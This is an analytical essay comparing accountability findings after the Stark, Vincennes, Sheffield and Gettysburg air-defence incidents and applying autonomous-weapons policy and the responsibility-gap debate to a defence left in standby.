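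Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises the Navy's 152-page investigation. The data link between the ships and aircraft and the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had both been failing for weeks. Gettysburg's crew believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. The commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges, had "low situational awareness", and his team could not help him regain it. After the first report of the engagement, the strike group's battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order a halt. The investigators called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*.

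The penalties are harder to establish. A senior official told the Washington Examiner that the Navy had acted against all the operators involved. He said the measures could range from loss of a watch qualification to proceedings under military law, but he would not publish the results. According to Air Force Times, the Navy relieved Hodges in January 2025. This may have been a punishment, but officers also use "relieved" for an ordinary change of command. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) reports that the Navy removed the carrier's commanding officer for loss of confidence after a collision, but gives no such reason for Hodges.

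| Ship | Setting | Harm | Finding | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield, 1982 | Open war; defences unused | 20 dead | Two officers negligent | None |
| Stark, 1987 | Patrol near a war between others; defences unused | 37 dead | Collapse of readiness | Two reprimands and one admonition |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Battle with small boats; fired at an airliner | 290 dead | No negligence or culpable conduct | None; one censure withdrawn |
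| Gettysburg, 2024 | Combat with the Houthis; fired at friendly fighters | One aircraft lost, nobody killed | Decision neither reasonable nor prudent | Unpublished; commanding officer relieved |

Two other cases are useful comparisons more for the events themselves than for any penalty. In July 2006, a Hezbollah missile hit the Israeli corvette INS Hanit off Lebanon and killed four sailors. The crew had not engaged the missile. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot crews depended heavily on the computer's classification of targets, so these shootdowns are closer to what Brindel feared from automatic mode than the Vincennes shootdown is.

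No published finding from 2025 or 2026 appears to fault a commander for leaving air defences unused. The closest recent case is the USS Gettysburg investigation, which criticised a commander for using them.

### Explanations for the different outcomes

The number of deaths cannot explain the penalties, because the deadliest of the four cases ended with none. The nationality of the dead doesn't explain the general pattern either, because Sheffield's dead were British sailors and the Royal Navy punished nobody. Nationality may have made leniency towards Vincennes easier, since American politicians showed limited sympathy for the victims of Flight 655. When the administration proposed paying their relatives, few members of Congress at the hearing seemed to like the idea, according to Time.

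Active combat better explains the different outcomes. Vincennes was in a gun battle, while Stark was on patrol and had time to prepare. The battle also made an air attack more likely. American ships had challenged 125 Iranian military aircraft in the previous month, and none had attacked. Laplace's rule gives an estimated chance of 1 in 127 that the next one would attack. Rogers could reasonably put the chance much higher for an aircraft that seemed to be joining a fight. However, Fogarty found that Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters during the engagement. The rules allowed pursuit in some circumstances, but a commander who moves towards a fight has some responsibility for the confusion that follows.

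The Gettysburg case also weakens this explanation, because it shows that combat did not automatically excuse a wrongful shot. Gettysburg's crew was also in combat, against an enemy that had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times in little over a year, yet the investigators called the decision to fire unreasonable. The cases do differ, since a cruiser should know where its own carrier's aircraft are, and the Navy may have become stricter in the 36 years between them.

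The time Rogers and Moncrief had to decide differed less than we might expect. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Moncrief had about five minutes between the first lock-on and the first launch. But Moncrief could have used that time for harmless preparations, while Rogers had to make an irreversible choice. Brindel had known about the aircraft for an hour, so lack of time does not excuse him for the instructions he failed to give.

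The two cases differ most clearly in the effort each crew made. Vincennes's crew warned the aircraft nine times, asked for permission to engage and had a fire control radar ready. Stark's crew made two calls, both after the pilot had fired his first missile. This contrast matches the legal difference between dereliction and ineptitude. It does not explain the outcome of the Sheffield case, where the board found neglect much like Stark's but the officers escaped punishment.

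Institutional interest best explains why officers were not punished over the loss of HMS Sheffield. According to Cobain, the commander of the Falklands task force later wrote that Fieldhouse wanted to avoid "souring the general euphoria" after the victory. This account is unusually direct evidence, since officials seldom give such a motive for not punishing someone. Britain was also trying to sell destroyers of Sheffield's class while the findings were secret.

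The evidence for a similar motive in the Vincennes case is circumstantial. Time reported that some critics suspected officials of leaking the human-error explanation to protect the expensive Aegis system. But an official who wanted only to protect Aegis could have blamed the crew, and Crowe blamed neither the system nor the crew. President Reagan had already endorsed the shot as a justifiable defensive action, and the task force commander had approved it in advance, so a finding against Rogers would have embarrassed people well above him. Crowe had also told the public in July that the aircraft was descending. It counts in his favour that his endorsement accepted this was wrong, but an outside reviewer would have been more convincing.

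### Are the two judgments consistent?

The outcomes for the two crews are consistent if we judge both by what a careful officer would have done with the same information and time. Rogers, on Vincennes, had several reasons to fear an attack and tried to identify the aircraft before firing. Moncrief, on Stark, also had reasons to fear an attack but did very little. On this view, the Navy punished Stark's officers for an unready ship, not for holding their fire. No evidence suggests it would have objected if they had prepared every weapon and then decided not to shoot.

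Stark's officers would not have been cleared under Crowe's standard either. He gave Rogers latitude because a commander in a fight cannot resolve every uncertainty. That reasoning would excuse Moncrief for not shooting at an aircraft he thought was friendly, but it would not excuse the empty weapons console, which was easy to notice.

The argument for inconsistency is stronger for the officers below the captain. Moncrief on Stark and Rogers's air-threat adviser on Vincennes both missed something shown on a screen in the room. Navy medical experts suggested that the Vincennes sailor who reported that the aircraft was descending had unconsciously made the evidence fit what he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Stark's watch may have done the same when it heard an aircraft labelled "assumed friendly" and paid too little attention to its lock-on. This kind of error was treated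 as an effect of stress in the Vincennes case, but it contributed to the end of an officer's career in the Stark case.

Stress explains part of the difference, and Moncrief had also neglected more things over a longer period. But Crist specifically criticized the adviser for failing to make a check that would have taken a second or two. A private letter seems a modest response to that. Crowe objected that the letter would not stay private, which was a reason to correct the adviser another way but had no bearing on whether he had been careless.

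Both captains also relied on their crews. Crowe thought Rogers was entitled to trust his watch, and Brindel had trusted Moncrief in much the same way. The comparison is imperfect because Rogers was in the combat information center asking for information, while Brindel left the bridge without an answer to his last question. Still, if relying on subordinates is a defence for Rogers, Brindel deserves some credit for it too.

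The clearest inconsistency is in how the officers were held accountable. The Defense Department removed Stark's three officers without waiting for a ruling on their culpability. Vincennes's crew had misidentified an airliner, misread its altitude and killed 290 people. In his endorsement, Crowe addressed culpability at length but hardly considered whether the Navy could still have confidence in Rogers and his team. He could have cleared Rogers of negligence and still recommended a change of command.

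The Navy was probably right to treat Stark's officers as more culpable than Rogers, but it was wrong to apply strict accountability to Stark and not to Vincennes. The Gettysburg investigation came closer to treating accountability as extending up the chain of command. Vice Admiral George Wikoff wrote that he, as fleet commander, had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the strike group, according to Air Force Times. No senior officer published a similar admission about Stark.

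### How unequal penalties shift the decision

A commander who expects unequal penalties may use automatic mode at the wrong times. Suppose he adds what will happen to his career to the earlier comparison of a hit with a wrongful shootdown. The condition for using automatic mode becomes:

*p* × *q* × (*L*ₕ + *K*ₕ) > (1 − *p*) × *r* × (*L*ₛ + *K*ₛ)

As before, *p* is the chance of an attack, *q* the chance that the gun stops it, and *r* the chance that the gun fires on a harmless aircraft. *L*ₕ and *L*ₛ are the losses from a hit and from a wrongful shootdown. *K*ₕ and *K*ₛ are the penalties the commander expects for each, measured by how much he dreads them compared with the losses.

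The penalties move the commander's threshold unless they are in the same proportion as the losses. The table uses illustrative numbers and assumes that the two losses are equal, that the gun stops half of all attacks, and that the commander gives any penalty as much weight as the loss.

| Penalty the commander expects | Highest acceptable *r* if the chance of attack is 1 in 5 | Lowest chance of attack that justifies automatic mode if *r* is 0.05 |
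|---|---|---|
| None, or equal penalties | 0.125 | 1 in 11 |
| Only for being hit | 0.25 | 1 in 21 |
| Only for a wrongful shootdown | 0.0625 | 1 in 6 |

A commander who expects a penalty only for being hit would accept twice the risk to a harmless aircraft and switch the gun to automatic when an attack was only about half as likely. If he cared only about his career, he would use automatic mode however likely the gun was to shoot down a friendly pilot. A commander who expects a penalty only for shooting down a harmless aircraft would leave automatic mode off even when an attack was quite likely. Brindel's story about the airliner that an American ship nearly shot down suggests that commanders in early 1987 may have been closer to this second position.

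These distortions come from punishing outcomes. A captain who knew only that Brindel lost his career and Rogers did not might reasonably conclude that he should fire when in doubt. If he also read the reasons, he would learn that Brindel and Moncrief accepted accountability for poor readiness. He could avoid the same punishment by keeping an operator at the panel, calling the pilot early and making sure the watch knew his orders, none of which makes a wrongful shootdown more likely.

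Penalties for carelessness would therefore distort a captain's choice much less than penalties for a bad result, provided the Navy applied them to both kinds of mistake. A captain should expect a penalty for leaving a gun unattended even if no missile comes, and for failing to check an aircraft's altitude even if it turns out to be hostile. He also needs to be able to find out what earlier officers did wrong. The Navy blacked out Sharp's opinions on Stark and did not publish the penalties for Gettysburg, so other commanders may have little to learn from except the outcomes.

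## Applying present autonomous weapons policy to a defence left off

Governments have written most of their policy on autonomous weapons since the attack on Stark, and it mainly concerns who is accountable when a weapon fires. Stark's officers left their automatic defence in standby. None of the present rules bound them in 1987, and a commanding officer who did the same today would not break most of them. The case against him would still rest on his general duty to protect the ship.

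### The American directive

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since, so the 2023 text remains the best guide.

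The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator "once activated". The Phalanx fits this definition in automatic mode. In manual mode it works more like what the directive calls a semi-autonomous weapon, which may find, track and rank targets while an operator decides which to engage. In standby it works in neither way, because nobody has activated it.

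Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", if the targets are materiel. Two Exocets about two minutes away would clearly count as a time-critical attack, so a commanding officer today could not argue that Pentagon policy is against automatic defence as such. But the exemption only spares the weapon's developers a review and does not require anyone to switch the weapon on.

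The exemption also assumes that an operator supervises the weapon. The directive requires a design that lets operators stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. The Phalanx had such a design, but Stark's operator left the panel at 20:50. If the watch had selected automatic mode without replacing him, no one would have been assigned to supervise the gun. Present policy therefore gives another reason to replace the operator before changing the mode.

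Several other clauses bear on the Stark facts:

| What the directive requires | Who must do it | How it applies to Stark |
|---|---|---|
| A design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Developers and the armed services | The gun's manual and automatic modes allowed this; the crew used neither |
| Controls that show the weapon's status clearly | Developers and the armed services | A clear display would not have helped while nobody was watching the panel |
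| Appropriate care, in line with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement | Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon | Nobody ordered the gun to fire, but someone left it in standby |
| Training and doctrine that explain what the weapon can and cannot do | The armed services | The crew misunderstood where they could fire the gun to calibrate it |
| Including such weapons in mission planning "as appropriate" | Combatant commanders, such as the head of Central Command | No released order from above the ship fixed a setting |

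The directive's duty of care comes closest to covering a gun left in standby. In the ordinary sense of the word, operating a Phalanx includes choosing between standby, manual and automatic, so a careless choice might breach the clause. But the standards the clause names mostly limit the use of force. The exception is the rules of engagement, which already made Stark's commanding officer responsible for protecting his unit. Even on a generous reading, the directive would add little to the duty Brindel had in 1987.

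The directive's definition of failure is more helpful to a critic of standby. Developers must reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. Under the definition, this does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". A gun in standby achieves that lowest level of risk but defends nobody. The clause governs how developers design and test weapons, so it would not be grounds for convicting a ship's officer, but it does show that the Pentagon recognises a drawback in a weapon that never fires.

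Officials sometimes describe the policy more strictly than the text supports. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that under the directive a human operator had "always been in the loop". But the directive allows some weapons, once activated, to choose and engage targets without further human input. An officer who took the official's description literally might think that policy forbade automatic mode. The same official said that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully, which again concerns using a system, not leaving it off.

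### The United Nations principles and talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. In 2019 its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons agreed on eleven guiding principles. Under one, humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Another calls for accountability in developing, deploying and using autonomous weapons, through a responsible chain of human command.

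A decision "on the use" of a weapon can be a decision against using it, so the first of these principles could cover a commanding officer who deliberately keeps a defence off. The principle fits the Stark case less well, because the released findings record no such decision. Even where it applies, it requires only that a human be accountable and does not specify what a careful human would have done.

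Under a third principle, states should consider how the technology could help them comply with humanitarian law. The law's rules on precautions mainly protect civilians, so a warship's crew could hardly use this principle to claim a right to automatic protection.

The group adopted its latest report by consensus on 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries supported it. A few days later, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, summarised the agreed elements in a session covered by the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The elements include control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, measures to reduce risk, and measures on responsibility and accountability. The session's transcript was generated automatically, so it is better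 evidence of the report's subjects than of its exact wording.

According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. On that reading, a crew could use automatic mode if people had chosen it properly beforehand. But a requirement to control force so that it stays lawful does not apply to a commander who uses no force, so leaving Stark's gun idle would have met it.

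Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over weapons. Stark's crew had complete control over the Phalanx in the sense that it could not fire without them, but they lacked the attention and information to use that control well. A rule against excessive autonomy would not have provided either.

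The convention's review conference in November 2026 did not produce a binding rule. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a clear majority had backed negotiating a protocol by 2028, but Russia rejected the word "negotiate". Early on 21 November the states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its legal status. Løvold favours a treaty and harshly criticises the result, but his account of the changing drafts is specific enough to be useful.

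One of the drafts that Russia resisted included a promise of "prohibitions and restrictions". Such rules limit when a commander may use a weapon, so a successful negotiation would probably not have changed the treatment of a case like Stark's, in which a defence was left off.

### Duties of careful use and the duty to protect

Most of these rules are conditional: if people use an autonomous weapon, they must do so carefully and lawfully. Someone can therefore comply by not using the weapon at all, but may still fail in a separate duty to act. An ambulance driver who stays at home after an emergency call breaks no speed limit but fails in the duty to reach the patient.

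Like the ambulance driver, a commanding officer can breach his duty by doing nothing. The rules of engagement in force in 1987 implied this by making protection of the ship his responsibility. Similarly, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's standing rules of 2005 gave unit commanders an obligation as well as a right to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. The obligation to use force begins only when one of those appears, but a commander cannot meet it in the last two minutes unless his crew has already prepared the weapons. The obligation therefore implies a duty to prepare them.

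The general duty does not prescribe particular measures. A commanding officer could meet it with a staffed panel, manual mode, armed chaff and an early radio call, so a prosecutor relying on it would have to show that the officer's measures as a whole were inadequate. The Navy judged Stark's officers on this basis, and it could bring much the same dereliction case today without mentioning Directive 3000.09.

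### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument that autonomous weapons undermine responsibility. He argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then asked who could be held responsible if a highly autonomous weapon, able to learn and choose its own targets, killed people it should have spared.

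The programmers of an autonomous weapon could not have predicted everything it would learn, and they might have warned the military about its limits. The commanding officer sent it into action but did not control its choice of target. Blaming the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed, which philosophers call a responsibility gap, and that using such weapons would therefore be wrong.

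The Stark case has no such gap, because the deaths did not result from the Phalanx selecting a target. People left it in standby, and Moncrief, Brindel and the senior technician could each have acted to change that.

The released record does not show who put the gun in standby, but that is only missing evidence, which a log or a truthful witness could supply. In the case Sparrow describes, we could know every fact about what happened and still find nobody to blame.

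Automatic mode would not have created a responsibility gap on Stark either. The Phalanx applied fixed tests, and Brindel knew that it might fire at harmless aircraft. If he had selected automatic mode and the gun had shot one down, he could fairly have been held responsible for taking a risk he understood. Sparrow's argument is therefore no reason for a commander to keep a gun of this kind switched off.

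### A commander who does not know the error rate

Suppose a ship carries a newer defence whose software has learned to recognise threats from examples. The system's developers tested it over open ocean, but the ship is now patrolling near a busy airport. The commanding officer asks how often the system would fire at a harmless aircraft there, and nobody can tell him. He leaves the automatic mode off, keeps a trained operator at the panel and reports the problem. A missile then arrives too fast for the operator to stop it, and sailors die.

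His decision is much easier to defend than what happened on Stark, because he considered the setting and used other protection. Whether he was right depends on how likely an attack was. The earlier comparison of a hit with a wrongful shootdown gave the highest acceptable value of *r*, the chance that the gun fires on a harmless aircraft. We can now ask how much testing would be needed to show that *r* is below that limit.

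If the system has let *n* harmless aircraft pass without firing, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below *r* when:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The table applies this to the limits calculated earlier for Stark, which assumed that the gun stops half of all attacks.

| Basis for the chance of attack | Error-free passes needed if the losses are equal | Error-free passes needed if a wrongful shootdown is ten times worse |
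|---|---|---|
| Any Iraqi anti-shipping mission | 1,976 | 19,771 |
| Ships hit per mission | 42 | 433 |
| After the lock-on and the turn | 23 | 239 |

On a routine patrol, an unknown error rate is a good reason to leave automatic mode off, since a service might need thousands of realistic trials to measure it. When an attack looks likely, a few dozen trials without an error could be enough to justify turning it on, and leaving it off after that needs a better reason. The trials have to resemble the conditions the ship will meet, because two thousand passes over empty ocean might reveal little about how the system would treat an airliner climbing out of a coastal airport.

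The commanding officer cannot run these trials himself. The Department of Defense directive requires the armed services to test autonomous weapons realistically and to monitor for changes in the operating environment that call for more tests. If they sent the ship to sea without doing both, much of the fault is theirs. The commanding officer would be at fault if the results existed and he never asked for them, or if he knew of the uncertainty and said nothing. Brindel's decision not to report the gun's failed tests was closer to the second case.

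It may turn out that everyone acted reasonably and nobody was culpable. The commanding officer would still be accountable because of his post. This absence of fault would differ from Sparrow's responsibility gap, because here we can examine each person's choice and find it reasonable.

Sparrow's problem becomes more serious if the commanding officer switches this system on and it destroys an airliner for reasons nobody could have foreseen. One answer is that he accepted responsibility when he chose to run an unknown risk. Sparrow thought this answer became less fair as weapons became more autonomous. It seems adequate if the commander knew the risk was unknown and could have waited, but it is weaker if he had seconds to choose and his superiors had assured him the system was safe.

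### Whether commanders owe their crews automation

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher and former Air Force officer, argued in *Moral Predators* (2010) that armed forces can have a duty to use drones. He based this on what he called the principle of unnecessary risk. Under this principle, someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must not expose that person to a potentially lethal risk unless taking it helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The safer means must also be just and must not make the world worse. For example, a commander who has a bomb disposal robot needs a good reason to send a technician to the bomb instead.

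Strawser was writing about remotely piloted aircraft, with a person deciding when to fire, and he treated autonomous weapons as a separate and more troubling question. Extending his principle to the Phalanx therefore takes an additional argument. It could run as follows:

1. Stark's superiors and its commanding officer ordered sailors to patrol where a missile might kill them.
2. A ready automatic defence would have reduced that risk.
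3. Leaving the defence off did not help the patrol.
4. Switching it on would not have put an unacceptable risk on anyone else.
5. They therefore owed it to the crew to have the defence ready and on.

Strawser's principle concerns risks at the time of the order, and Brindel believed that the gun would work, so the second premise does not require proof that it would have stopped the missiles. The third premise is plausible because leaving the gun idle does not help a radar picket gather more information. Brindel could reply, however, that avoiding incidents with friendly aircraft was part of the mission.

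The fourth premise is the weakest. Automatic mode protects sailors partly by moving risk on to pilots and passengers flying nearby. The sailors joined an armed service and can defend their ship in other ways, while airline passengers have not agreed to such risk and cannot defend themselves. Military ethicists commonly hold that soldiers must accept some extra danger to spare civilians, and a duty to use automation seems to reverse this.

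A defender of the duty can reply that the principle already contains the necessary limit, because wronging outsiders is not an acceptable way to protect the crew. The duty would then be to choose the safest option for the crew among those that are fair to everyone else. For Stark, this gives the same answer as the earlier comparison of risks, which was manual mode on an ordinary day and supervised automatic mode once the aircraft had locked on and turned.

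This reply succeeds, but it makes the duty much narrower than a duty to use automation whenever it protects the crew. It also depends on facts the commanding officer may not have. If he cannot tell whether an airliner is nearby, he cannot be confident that the fourth premise is true, and the better course is to gather information and use chaff, which does not shoot at anyone.

Recent American policy encourages adoption more strongly than Strawser does, but it places the duty on institutions. In the White House memorandum, Trump ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers, and said that AI could help protect American forces. He also made commanders accountable, but in a clause about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, not the defence of ships.

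Another part of the memorandum, closer to the Stark problem, directs agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on for their missions. The stated reason is to protect those forces. The same concern could apply to a defence that their own officers leave off, but the memorandum gives commanders no matching instruction. The difference makes sense because a commander may need to switch a weapon off to prevent a wrongful shootdown, and has a responsibility for the ship that a supplier does not.

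Strawser's principle applies to everyone who gives the order, including officers above the ship's captain. The officers who sent Stark to the Gulf owed the crew a defence they could maintain and practise with, yet the Middle East Force had no gunnery targets available there. A commanding officer can choose only among the settings he has, and his superiors largely determine whether he has good reason to trust those settings.
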